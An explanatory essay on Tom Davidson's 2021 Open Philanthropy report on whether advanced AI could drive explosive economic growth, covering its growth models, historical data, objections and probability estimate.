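# How Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on explosive growth weighed objections and reached its probability

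## What the report asked, and the growth theory behind it

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) is a report on whether the world economy could grow about ten times faster this century than it does now. Davidson wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He measured the economy by gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, and defined "explosive growth" as GWP growth above 30% a year. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible, with a probability of about 30%.

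Gross world product (GWP) has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Output doubles every 20 to 30 years at that rate and would double every two to three years at 30%. Davidson's blog post *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) illustrates the faster rate by imagining past changes at ten times their actual speed. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity into factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at that speed. The first commercial mobile phone cost about $10,000 in 1983, and getting from there to some 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years. Not every field would have to speed up. Fundamental physics, for example, might move no faster than today, as long as other sectors made up the difference. Davidson did not claim that such growth would be good, which would depend on its effects on human welfare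 and the planet.

### Why Open Philanthropy asked

Open Philanthropy funds work on risks from advanced AI, and it wanted to estimate when "transformative AI" might arrive to help decide how much to prioritize this work relative to its other causes. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had drafted a forecast. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, she described transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. The Industrial Revolution had sped up world growth roughly tenfold, so her draft defined transformative AI as AI that causes another tenfold increase, raising the growth of gross world product (GWP) to about 20–30% a year. She thought there was about an 80% chance that such AI would exist by 2100.

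Davidson granted that this is a high probability for an extraordinary claim, and he checked whether economics gave a reason to reject the claim. If economists had strong grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100, then transformative AI in Cotra's sense could not arrive this century, but he found no such grounds.

So the report began as an attempt to find out whether economics rules out explosive growth. Most of its argument supports the conclusion that economics does not, which is a much weaker result than showing that explosive growth is likely. Davidson then estimated a probability, but he based it partly on forecasts of AI progress from outside the report, including Cotra's, so it is not an independent check on her forecast. The estimate is also his own rather than Open Philanthropy's. When Open Philanthropy listed its staff's main writings on AI in October 2024, it put the report under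 AI timelines and added that it had no institutional view on these questions.

### What counts as explosive growth

The report uses two definitions of explosive growth. In the main text, it means GWP growth above 30% a year by 2100, with no minimum duration. In Appendix G, where Davidson derives his probability of about 30%, it means growth in GWP per person above 30% a year, in a period that lasts more than ten years and begins before 2100.

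The ten-year rule makes the biggest difference. Suppose output grows by 35% a year for three years in the 2070s, until a shortage of some raw material stops the growth. The world economy would then be about two and a half times as large as before. This case meets the main text's definition but not Appendix G's. Ten years of growth at 30% would multiply income per person by almost 14.

Counting per person matters less, at least while population changes slowly. If GWP grows by 31% and population by 1.5%, output per person grows by only 29%, so the year qualifies only under the main text's definition. If output per person grows by 30.5% and population falls by 1%, GWP grows by about 29%, so the year qualifies only under Appendix G's. Both years are close to the 30% threshold. The two measures could differ much more with whole-brain emulation, or running human minds on computers, which Davidson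 mentions as another possible route to fast growth. If statisticians counted emulated minds as people, GWP could grow by 30% a year while output per person stayed the same.

Read literally, the main text's definition would also count as explosive growth a year in which the world economy grew by 30% while recovering from a collapse. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a later review of the same question, excludes such recoveries by requiring GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. Appendix G's ten-year rule has nearly the same effect, since a recovery could last ten years at 30% only if the collapse had destroyed more than nine-tenths of income per person.

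Both of Davidson's events differ slightly from Cotra's. AI that raised growth to 22% would be transformative by her definition but would fall short of explosive growth by his. However, her definition requires AI to cause the growth, while his counts growth from any source.

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of a draft, the economist Anton Korinek raised a more basic worry by asking "growth in what?" GWP counts final goods, meaning what people consume and invest in. The server farm that runs an AI system counts as investment, but GWP excludes most of the energy and maintenance the system uses, because they are intermediate goods. Korinek imagined two islands, where humans on one sell oil to AIs on the other and buy marvelous services in return. The AI island's economy almost doubles every year. The human island's measured output rises only modestly, because AI services make up a small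 part of what humans buy and because energy keeps getting more expensive. He called an AI take-off alongside a fairly stagnant human economy one of his central scenarios.

That outcome would meet neither of Davidson's definitions, so a low probability of explosive growth would be poor evidence that AI will have little effect. A funder worried about AI would surely care about such an outcome, but Davidson kept GWP as his measure and acknowledged the possibility in a footnote. Appendix G gives no separate probability for the main text's looser definition. Most of the differences make Appendix G's version harder to meet, so its 30% is, if anything, a little low for the main text's definition.

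### Inputs, ideas and returns

Growth models describe how inputs combine to produce output and how those inputs change over time. For example, a bakery with ten ovens and ten bakers might make 1,000 loaves a day. The ovens are capital, the durable equipment that helps produce output, and the bakers are labor. If the bakers find a better way to organize the work and make 1,100 loaves with the same ovens in the same hours, the extra 10% is a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not explain. Davidson mostly uses TFP as a stand-in for technology.

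If the owner buys more ovens but hires nobody, the first ten might add 200 loaves and the next ten only 30, because the bakers soon have more ovens than they can tend. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Davidson uses the example of laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them would raise output, but once the world has ten billion, another billion would add almost nothing because nobody would be free to use them.

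An input is accumulable if it grows because output grows. If the bakery spends a tenth of its income on ovens and this buys one oven a year, then twice the income buys two a year. Capital is accumulable in every growth model. Labor is accumulable only if more output leads to more workers, and higher bread sales do not by themselves increase the number of bakers.

Suppose the owner opens a second, identical bakery. Twenty ovens and twenty bakers make 2,000 loaves, so doubling capital and labor has doubled output (constant returns). The second bakery needs its own ovens and staff, but it can use the same recipe, as could any number of other bakeries. This property of ideas is called non-rivalry, an insight that Davidson credits to a 1990 paper by the economist Paul Romer. If technology also doubles, so that each bakery makes twice as much with the same ovens and staff, the two bakeries make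 4,000 loaves. Doubling all three inputs has quadrupled output, which is an example of increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

Whether growth speeds up depends on the returns to the inputs that are accumulable. Davidson illustrates this with an economy that has a single input, capital K, and output Y = K^α. If people reinvest a fraction s of output and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate

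s × K^(α − 1).

If s is 10% and K starts at 1, growth begins at 10% a year for any value of α. When K reaches 4, growth has fallen to 5% if α is 0.5, stayed at 10% if α is 1, and risen to 20% if α is 1.5. The last case is super-exponential growth, in which the yearly growth rate keeps rising.

Davidson adopted this framing at the urging of Korinek, who had read a draft that heavily emphasized whether labor in particular was growing. Korinek suggested asking instead which inputs can accumulate, and whether the returns to those inputs together are decreasing, constant or increasing. If returns are decreasing, growth dies out unless something outside the model, such as population growth, sustains it.

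### The ideas feedback loop

On the account Davidson favors, labor was accumulable for most of history. Food was scarce, so higher output let more people survive and have children. More people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Capital, labor and technology all grew with output, and together they had increasing returns.

Davidson asks readers to imagine that every 100 new ideas allow the population to double. A small population ten thousand years ago might take 3,000 years to come up with the first 100 ideas. After doubling, it might need 1,000 years for the next 100, and after doubling again, only 300. Growth accelerates because there are more people to come up with ideas, even though nobody has become cleverer.

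Then, from around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose, a shift called the demographic transition. New ideas now made people richer and better educated instead of increasing their number, which broke the loop. Population kept growing, but extra output no longer drove that growth. If the theory is right, economic growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and in the richest countries it did. Output per person there has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1900.

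Davidson's summary attributes the change to capital and technology alone not having increasing returns. This is slightly imprecise, because in the bakery, doubling technology alone can double the number of loaves, so doubling the ovens as well more than doubles it, even with no new bakers. A footnote explains more exactly that without accumulable labor, the returns to the remaining inputs are too small to overcome the rising difficulty of research. Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more researchers. Extra output had stopped supplying them, but population growth still did, so growth held steady instead of collapsing.

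AI could restore this feedback loop. Davidson considers a machine that can do any human job more cheaply than a person, which he calls an AI robot. Total labor then equals human labor plus AI labor, and society can increase AI labor by investing output in building more AI systems. More ideas lead to more output, more output to more AI systems, and more AI systems to more ideas. AI systems can also add to AI labor more directly by designing better chips and writing more efficient software, which allows more of them to run on the same budget.

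The new loop would be stronger than the old one in one respect. Davidson examines a 2001 growth model by the economist Charles Jones in which raising a child takes a fixed amount of a parent's time. This limits births, and therefore how fast the workforce can grow, even if nobody chooses a smaller family. Factories that build computers don't have this limit. They have others, but whether those would keep growth below 30% is a separate question from whether the loop exists.

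The loop also requires AI that can replace people across a very wide range of work, including advanced research, starting companies and running factories. If people remain essential to some part of the process, they may limit how fast it runs.

### The arguments in favor

Davidson's first argument for taking explosive growth seriously is that idea-based models explain why growth sped up for thousands of years and why it then stopped speeding up, and they imply that AI able to replace workers would start the acceleration again. A skeptic can dispute this account of history, since many economists prefer to explain modern growth by a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution. A skeptic can also dispute the analogy between a growing population and a growing stock of machines.

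The second argument starts from models that economists built to explain the steady growth since 1900. When Davidson changes one assumption, letting capital substitute for labor much more easily, many of these models produce explosive growth. This usually requires the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, to rise above 1, so that enough capital can replace any worker.

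Davidson's report analyzes a model by William Nordhaus in which growth accelerates once capital can do the work of labor, even if AI does no research and technology improves at a steady, assumed rate. Output is then roughly A × K, where A is the level of technology and K the stock of capital. Capital grows at the rate sA − δ, where s is the share of output reinvested and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. If, for illustration, s is 25%, δ is 5% and A is 0.4, capital grows by 5% a year. It grows by 15% a year once technology has doubled, and by 35% after another doubling.

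In other models, the conditions for explosive growth are stricter. Davidson reports that the models he studied give explosive growth for realistic parameter values when AI automates both the production of goods and the discovery of ideas, but only for some realistic values when it automates just one. A model fitted to a century in which machines needed people may not apply to a world in which they do not, a worry Davidson shares to a degree. He also notes that the first two arguments use partly overlapping mathematics, so they should not count as independent evidence.

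The third argument is for readers who distrust all of these models. Ten thousand years ago, on rough estimates, the world economy took about 3,000 years to double, and it now takes about 30. An economist living a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined what would cause this acceleration, and economists today may be no better placed to imagine the next one. This argument from humility is a reason not to rule out explosive growth, but it doesn't show how probable such growth is or what would cause it.

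Growth in the richest countries has not accelerated since 1900 and seems to have slowed over the past 20 years. Davidson counts this somewhat against explosive growth, more for forecasts of the near future than for the whole century. But he points out that growth has slowed before. It seems to have risen between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, then slowed for about a thousand years, perhaps because of the decline of Rome, and after that it rose higher than ever.

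## Three readings of the growth record, and the weight each received

The growth record supports different forecasts depending on where a forecaster starts. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and someone who starts there will expect similar growth until 2100. Davidson called this the standard story. In his explosive growth story, the forecaster starts in 10,000 BCE, sees growth climb from almost nothing to 3% a year, and may expect it to keep climbing. He also described an ignorance story for people who distrust both. On this view, nobody should rule out another rise in growth, because growth has risen a great deal in the past and nobody fully understands why.

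Besides steady growth, the standard story includes forecasts in which growth fades by 2100 or reaches 4%. Going by the raw data alone, Davidson would put some weight on both the recent trend and the long-run trend. He would rely more on the recent trend for the next few decades, because its data are better, and increasingly on the long-run trend for later dates. He never gave the three stories numerical weights. They affected his final estimate indirectly, through his choices about which growth models to believe and how seriously to take each objection.

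### The standard story

Economists have two main formal methods for projecting output to 2100. One is statistical and treats growth per person as μ + u, where μ is a constant long-run average and u is a deviation that averages zero over time. In the two papers of this kind that Davidson read, average growth is about 2% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so 30% growth is more than 25 standard deviations away. This is much weaker evidence against explosive growth than it seems, because the equation does not allow the long-run average to rise. It would produce a constant average even if fitted to data with obvious acceleration.

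The other method calculates output from capital, labor and technology, and usually assumes that technology in the leading countries will keep improving at its recent rate. Both methods are reasonable if this century resembles the last one, but whether it will is the question in dispute.

Davidson considered a survey of experts the most compelling evidence on this side, because experts can allow for a break in the trend. In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) compared this survey with a statistical forecast and found that both gave much more uncertainty than climate research had assumed. A panel of peers nominated the experts, who came from different fields. The experts saw a reminder about overconfidence and answered three practice questions. Each then gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for the average yearly growth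 of world output per person up to 2100. The researchers trimmed the extreme answers, averaged the rest and fitted a normal curve with a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12%.

According to Davidson's appendix, no expert's 90th percentile growth forecast was above 6% (his main text says 5%). An expert could have answered this way and still believed there was a 9% chance of explosive growth, but Davidson thought this unlikely, and the fitted curve implies a chance far below 1%.

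He had three reservations. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specializing in it. Few people specialize in it, and Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus called the literature on long-run forecasts thin in an earlier version of the paper, *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Productivity Growth*. The survey also gave the experts growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question about recent American growth, but no information about the earlier acceleration or what AI might do. (Newer surveys do ask economists about AI.) Finally, the survey didn't ask about outcomes the experts considered less than 10% likely, which for most of them would presumably have included explosive growth.

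Another problem is that the survey asked about average growth over the whole period. If growth per person ran at 2% from 2018, except for a burst of 30% a year in the last ten years of the century, the average would be only about 5%. With a three-year burst, it would be about 2.9%, less than one standard deviation above the experts' mean. So the survey is good evidence that the experts did not expect a long explosion beginning around 2050, but much weaker evidence about what they thought of a short or late one.

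### The explosive growth story

On the estimates that Davidson used, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. In 2020 his colleague David Roodman fitted a single equation to this record. Leaving out its random part and a very small correction, the equation is

growth rate = s × Y^B,

where Y is GWP and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth stays the same as the economy expands, and if B is positive, growth speeds up. Roodman's estimate of B was 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Growth of 3% becomes 4.4% after one doubling and 6.4% after two. The doublings also come faster and faster, so output reaches infinity at a finite date. With the random part included, the median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2034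 and 2065.

Errors in the old data hardly affect these dates: when Roodman moved all the data points to the top or the bottom of their uncertainty ranges, the median shifted by less than five years. Leaving out old data changes the median more. Davidson found that it is 2051 if the record starts in the year 1, 2098 if it starts in 1300, and 2171 if it starts in 1600, although the equation fits the data badly in the last two cases. The forecast of explosive growth this century therefore depends on comparing modern growth with the slow growth of the distant past, for which the data are poorest. Davidson thought the true figures might show roughly constant growth from 5000 BCE to 1600.

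If the rise in growth came mostly from the Industrial Revolution, a one-time jump would explain the record better than steady acceleration. Davidson fitted the equation separately to the data before 1600 and after 1800 to see how much depends on that period. B, which sets how much growth rises as the economy gets larger, fell to 0.18 for the early data and 0.03 for the late data. A doubling of the economy then multiplies growth by only 1.13 in the early period and 1.02 in the late one. Davidson took the rise in both periods as slight evidence for steady acceleration. But the rise is so slow that the median date for explosive growth is 2951 on the early data and 2213 on the late data. The early result is also fragile, since B rose to 0.50 when he started the data in 5000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE.

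The best independent evidence for steady acceleration comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared five regions that had no contact with each other ten thousand years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with more people should have ended up with better technology. By 1500 the ranking by technology matched the ranking by initial population exactly. An exact match would happen by chance only once in 120 times, but other explanations are possible. Eurasia, for example, seems to have had better plants and animals for farming than Australia. Modern countries can't provide a similar test, because they copy each other's ideas.

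Davidson concluded that the link from population to ideas probably matters a great deal, and that important structural changes also happened around the Industrial Revolution. Even a reader who prefers to explain the record by a single jump would need a reason to think another won't follow. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modeled history as a series of steady growth rates separated by jumps, and he tentatively predicted another jump by 2100, to an economy that doubles every two weeks or less. Davidson thought there had been too few jumps to predict the next one, so he took Hanson's view of history to lead to the ignorance story.

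### Starting from today's growth rate

Roodman's equation overestimates recent growth. Its median prediction for world growth in 2020 was 7.1%, but actual growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous 20 years. It treats random influences in one period as independent of those in the next, so after a spell of low growth its forecast returns at once to the long-run curve.

Real growth seems to have longer runs of good and bad luck than the equation assumes. When the equation predicts each observation from earlier data alone, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is above its 90th percentile, and output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 is between the 20th and 30th. Davidson called the recent figures surprising but not hugely so, which is fair for each one alone. But if they were independent, the chance of all four falling below the 30th percentile would be 0.3^4, or less than 1%. This suggests that recent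 growth has been low for some lasting reason.

He therefore built a variant, the growth multiplier model, that starts from the current growth rate. It divides history into periods in which GWP grew by the same factor, such as a doubling, and calculates the average growth rate in each. Dividing each period's rate by the previous period's gives a list of growth multipliers. For example, GWP grew 1.19 times as fast from 2000 to 2019 as it did from 1977 to 2000. To forecast the next period's growth rate, the model multiplies the latest rate by a random multiplier from the list.

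Suppose growth is now 4% and the draw is 1.25. Growth in the next period is 4% × 1.25 = 5%. At 5% a year, the economy doubles in about 14 years (ln 2 / ln 1.05), so a period that began in 2019 ends in 2033. The next draw multiplies that 5%. A low draw reduces growth in every later period, because growth has no tendency to return to an earlier trend.

The average multiplier for a doubling is about 1.4. If every draw were 1.4, growth would pass 30% at the sixth draw, in about 2056. The simulated median is later, partly because slowdowns lengthen a doubling by more than equally large speed-ups shorten it. A fall in growth from 4% to 2% makes the next doubling 17 years longer, while a rise from 4% to 8% makes it only nine years shorter.

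Davidson preferred shorter periods, in which output grows by 60%. He also gave older data less weight, reducing the weight by 10% for each halving of GWP going back in time. An observation from 1940 then has 73% of the weight of one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE has 23%.

| Model | 10% chance of explosive growth by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | 2034 | 2043 | 2065 |
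| Growth multiplier, no discount | 2035 | 2082 | 2870 |
| Growth multiplier, older data discounted | 2036 | 2093 | never |

Starting from today's growth rate delays the median by about 40 years, and discounting old data delays it by about ten more. The discounted version gives a 15% chance that explosive growth never happens. This 15% results from Davidson's choice to add each multiplier he draws to the list, so that a run of slowdowns makes further slowdowns more likely. Without this step, the chance of "never" falls to zero and the median barely moves, to 2090.

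He did not take the precise dates seriously because they come from past output alone and leave out what people know about its causes. For instance, if AI will not affect the growth rate for another 30 years, he would push the median date back to about 2110. He was inclined to trust forecasts between those of the two models if AI that can replace workers arrives, and the standard story if it doesn't.

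### Why steady growth may not last

A weakness of the standard story is that economists have found it surprisingly hard to explain why growth should stay constant. In a simple model, the yearly improvement in technology is proportional to R × A^φ, where R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and φ is the research returns parameter, which describes how existing technology affects the productivity of further research. Dividing by A gives technology's growth rate, which is proportional to R × A^(φ − 1).

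If the number of researchers is constant, growth is constant only when φ is exactly 1. At 1.1 growth accelerates, and at 0.9 it fades. New technology helps researchers, but they also use up the easy discoveries, and there's no reason for these two effects to cancel exactly. Davidson compared this to breaking one tennis player's arm and the other's leg and expecting an even match. He found similar coincidences in many other models.

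Semi-endogenous growth models avoid the problem by setting φ below 1 and letting R, the number of researchers, grow. In these models, ideas get harder to find, so progress needs ever more researchers. Technology grows steadily if R grows 1 − φ times as fast as technology does. If φ is −1, for example, R must grow by 4% a year for technology to grow by 2%. The number of researchers grew roughly steadily in the 20th century.

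Davidson put about 75% on the claim that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of income. This explanation implies that growth will slow unless AI supplies more researchers. In the example, if growth in the number of researchers fell to 1% a year, growth in technology would gradually fall to 0.5%. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, and the share of people who do research can't rise forever. John Fernald and Charles Jones estimated in 2014 that the rising share of people in research accounted for 58% of growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. One projection from a semi-endogenous model has growth per person averaging 0.45% a year until 2100. Incomes would then rise by about 40% over 80 years, whereas at 2% a year they would almost quintuple.

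The 75% seems a little high. Population growth was already slowing during the 20th century, but income growth did not clearly slow until about 2000. Davidson answers that more research, better education and wider access to jobs made up the difference. That may well be true, but it means several unrelated changes happened to offset each other for decades, and he objected to other models because they relied on a coincidence.

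He also examined a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which growth stays constant because new firms keep spreading research more thinly. The model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population and that banning new products would send output to infinity. He found neither implication plausible. He still gave a 20% to 25% probability to some mechanism, perhaps an unknown one, keeping growth near 2% until 2100.

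The 75% makes steady growth less likely but doesn't by itself favor slow growth over explosive growth. The same models predict a slowdown if the number of researchers stops growing and, for realistic parameter values, explosive growth if machines can do the work of researchers and other workers. Which outcome is more likely therefore depends on whether AI can do that work.

### The rule for weighing objections

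Davidson distinguished three attitudes to explosive growth: confidence that it will happen, uncertainty, and confidence that it won't. He then asked how far an objection should move someone from the first attitude toward the last. He explained this most clearly when discussing the objection that Roodman's equation fails for the time before farming. When fitted to a million years of data, the equation gives civilization a 98% chance of eventual collapse. Davidson agreed that this might move someone from confidence in explosive growth to uncertainty. But he argued that doubts about a model that predicts explosive growth don't justify expecting growth to stay low, and that a skeptic who wants to rule out explosive growth has to reject every theory that makes it plausible.

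He rated the objections in both his main text and Appendix A, which discusses them in more detail. A dash means he gave no rating there.

| Objection | Main text | Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 30% is far outside the observed range | Unconvincing | Unconvincing |
| The models predict infinite output | Unconvincing | Unconvincing |
| Ideas are getting harder to find | Unconvincing | Partially convincing |
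| No sector shows early signs | Partially convincing | Partially convincing |
| People may remain essential to some tasks | Partially convincing | Partially convincing |
| Regulation, slow experiments and similar limits | Partially convincing | — |
| The evidence for the growth models is weak | — | Partially convincing |
| Past automation did not raise growth | — | Partially convincing |
| A physical limit on one essential task could hold back the rest | — | Partially convincing |
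| The ancient data are unreliable | — | Partially convincing |
| World growth has stopped accelerating | — | Partially convincing |
| Growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating long ago | — | Partially convincing |
| Roodman's model ignores current growth, trusts old data too much and fails before farming | — | Slightly convincing |

The two ratings for the difficulty of finding ideas differ, probably because the appendix adds a harder case in which AI does all the research but people are still needed to produce goods.

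Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed the report, praised it for balancing different views of historical growth. A skeptic could still object that the rule puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because 30% growth is an extraordinary claim and those who doubt it shouldn't have to refute every theory that allows it.

The rule suits Open Philanthropy's original question, whether economics rules out explosive growth, but it works less well for setting a probability. Individually weak objections can be strong together. If five independent objections each had a 20% chance of being decisive, the chance that none was decisive would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. Davidson accepted that the objections together moved him from the explosive growth story toward the ignorance story, but the ratings don't show how far. Someone who starts with a 1% probability of explosive growth could agree that no objection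 rules it out and stay at 1%.

He replies to such a skeptic that a forecaster who had always started with a very low probability of growth far above the observed range would have been badly wrong about both earlier tenfold increases. This is a good argument against extremely low probabilities, but it doesn't favor 30% over, say, 5%. Similarly, the arguments for explosive growth give a skeptic reason to be uncertain, but they don't establish that it will happen.

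### Objections from past and present growth

No country has sustained growth much above 10% a year, even China in its decades of rapid catch-up. Davidson replied that people in 1750 could have dismissed 3% growth for the same reason. He acknowledged that a tenfold increase to 30% by 2100 would be faster than any before it, but pointed out that the increases have been getting quicker. On his dates, growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and about 500 to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the next interval had shrunk by the same factor, growth would have reached 30% around 1940. So the lack of precedent should lower the probability of explosive growth somewhat, but it can't rule it out.

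The objection about infinite output is weaker. Many scientific theories work only within limits, as Newton's mechanics does at speeds well below that of light, and some models produce explosive growth without reaching infinite output. To predict explosive growth, a model only has to hold until growth reaches 30%. With Roodman's B of 0.55, growth rises tenfold when the economy becomes about 66 times larger. That is a large but finite extrapolation; by comparison, the world economy has grown about 35-fold since 1900, at 3% a year.

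The long period of steady growth in the richest countries is a more serious problem. Since about 1970, world growth has been slower than Roodman's equation implies, and GWP has grown 5.4-fold in that time. In the leading economies, growth stopped accelerating around 1900, and output has since grown 10- to 15-fold. When Roodman fitted his equation to French income per person, every observation after 1870 was below the median forecast. This happened even though rich countries were spending a growing share of their income on research, which should have made growth faster.

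Davidson's main answer is that the fall in birth rates broke the link from output to population, and that AI able to replace workers could restore it. If he is right, the slowdown is not evidence against explosive growth after such AI arrives. But the long-run trend is then hard to use as a forecast in its own right, because it will resume only if such AI arrives. For someone who doesn't accept his explanation, 120 years without acceleration is a good reason to lower the probability of explosive growth, though he thought this record left room for growth to speed up again.

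The last objection is that explosive growth should show up in some part of the economy before it shows up in the total. Manufacturing, for instance, grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution noticeably affected national output. In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus looked for such signs in American data up to 2014. If machines were replacing workers on the way to explosive growth, capital's share of income should be rising, with related changes in productivity, wages, and the price and quantity of capital. He ran seven tests. Five suggested the economy was not moving toward explosive growth. The other two suggested it was, but so slowly that extending the trend would put explosive growth around 2100. Data for information technology alone were slightly more favorable but still showed no sign of explosive growth within a few decades.

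How much Nordhaus's results matter depends on how early signs of explosive growth would appear. Davidson cited a forecast that the market for deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, would grow by 42% a year from 2017 to 2023. Suppose a sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and grows at that rate while everything else grows at 3%. After ten years it adds only about one percentage point to total growth, but after about 24 years total growth reaches 30%. Most small sectors slow down long before then, but the example shows that national statistics could look normal about 15 years before explosive growth. Tests on data up to 2014 therefore can't rule out explosive growth in the second half of the century. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 because of Nordhaus's results, but left his probability for 2050 to 2100 almost unchanged.

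## The objection that ideas are getting harder to find

In the semi-endogenous models that Davidson favored, steady progress already requires a growing number of researchers. If discoveries keep getting harder, even a huge workforce of AI researchers might struggle to speed up growth, let alone raise it to 30%.

He expresses the objection with the same research equation as before, written here as

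dA/dt = A^φ × X,

where dA/dt is the yearly improvement in technology A, and X is research effort, whether people or machines supply it. If the research returns parameter φ is 0, a given effort always adds the same amount to technology, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If φ is negative, the amount shrinks as well. Economists often define an idea as something that raises income by a fixed percentage, so in their sense ideas get harder to find whenever φ is below 1.

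The best-known estimate of φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues studied about 80 years of American data. Davidson reports their estimate for the economy as a whole as −2.1, far below 1.

Since steady growth requires research effort to grow 1 − φ times as fast as technology,

growth of technology = growth of research effort / (1 − φ).

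With φ at −2.1, research effort has to grow 3.1 times as fast as technology. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3%. For technology to grow by 30% a year, research effort would have to multiply by about 2.3 every year (1.3^3.1). No human workforce could grow that fast for long, so this objection would be close to decisive if people had to do the research.

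### If machines do the research and produce the goods

Davidson replied that the models he relied on already include falling research returns. They predict explosive growth anyway because AI that can replace workers lets research effort grow much faster than any population. In the simplest case, machines do all the work in both production and research:

Y = A × K and dA/dt = A^φ × K.

Here K is the stock of capital, including the computers that run the AI. As in Nordhaus's model, capital grows at the rate sA − δ (reinvestment minus wear), so better technology makes it grow faster. More capital means more research effort, and growth in technology speeds up whenever capital grows more than 3.1 times as fast as technology.

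If capital at first grows less than 3.1 times as fast as technology, technology's growth rate falls for a while. But technology still improves, and each improvement raises the growth rate of capital. Eventually capital grows more than 3.1 times as fast as technology, and the growth of both accelerates. A lower φ delays this acceleration but doesn't prevent it, as long as capital is growing at the start and technology has not reached a physical limit.

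The earlier example of Nordhaus's model, in which s is 25%, δ is 5% and capital initially grows by 5% a year, shows how long this might take when technology depends on research instead of improving at an assumed rate. Here φ is −2.1 and technology's initial growth is 1.3%.

| Level of technology | Years from the start | Growth of technology | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.3% | 5% |
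| 2 | 36 | 3.3% | 15% |
| 4 | 49 | 8.1% | 35% |
| 8 | 55 | 17.9% | 75% |

Output grows at the sum of the last two rates and passes 30% a little over 40 years after the start. If people reinvested half of output instead of a quarter, it would take less than 15 years. These numbers are only illustrative, and cheaper AI would give a higher starting growth rate. But they show a gap in the reply, because growth that keeps accelerating will eventually pass 30% but may not do so by 2100, especially if the machines arrive late in the century.

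### If goods still need people

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described a harder case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which Davidson discusses under their name for it, "search limits". Machines do all the research, but goods still need human labor L:

Y = A × L and dA/dt = A^φ × K.

If the number of workers is constant, output grows only as fast as technology (A). Society buys its research machines (K) out of that output, so over time the stock of machines also grows only as fast as technology. At φ = −2.1, the stock would need to grow 3.1 times as fast as technology to keep technology's growth rate steady. When K is proportional to A, that growth rate is proportional to A^φ, so each doubling of technology cuts it by more than three-quarters. Growth would accelerate only if φ were above 0.

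The real economy lies between these two cases, because capital already does part of the work of producing goods. Let Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α), where α is capital's share in production, and let machines do all the research. Over time capital grows about as fast as output, so it grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Steady progress needs it to grow 1 − φ times as fast as technology, so growth fades if φ is low enough that 1 − φ exceeds 1/(1 − α).

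| Capital's share in production (α) | Growth of research effort per 1% growth in technology | Growth fades if φ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (search limits) | 1% | 0 |
| 30% | 1.4% | −0.4 |
| 50% | 2% | −1 |
| 68% | 3.1% | −2.1 |
| 90% | 10% | −9 |
| 100% (full automation) | no limit | never |

Capital's share of income has been around 30% for the past 50 years. So at φ = −2.1, machines that did all the research but left production as it is would not make growth accelerate for long. Machines would also have to take over enough of production to raise capital's share above about two-thirds.

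These figures also explain why Davidson conceded in a footnote that growth might not accelerate if research returns diminished steeply enough. He thought this unlikely for plausible values if capital could replace labor in every job. If human work or natural resources still accounted for 10% of production, φ would have to be below −9 to stop the acceleration. This assumes the share stays at 10%, but if people are essential to some tasks, their share may rise as everything else gets cheaper.

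### Why Davidson still expected explosive growth

Davidson agreed that AI could do all the research without causing explosive growth. He still expected explosive growth to follow, and gave several reasons.

One is that growth would at least rise temporarily while machines were taking over research, because research effort would increase very quickly. This is true, but at φ = −2.1 the rise would be short. If technology is growing by 1.3% a year and research effort suddenly becomes 100 times larger and stays there, technology improves by about 68% in the first year and 21% in the second. After about 25 years its growth is back to 1.3%, and technology is only about 4.4 times better than at the start. If output rose at the same rate as technology, this would count as explosive growth under the main text's definition, but it would fall far short of the ten years that Appendix G requires.

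The reply he found most convincing is that automated research might lead to automated production. Working out how a machine can do a job is a kind of research, so AI that could do all research could also look for ways to replace the remaining workers. If it succeeded, the economy would move from the search-limits case to full automation, where growth accelerates whatever the value of φ.

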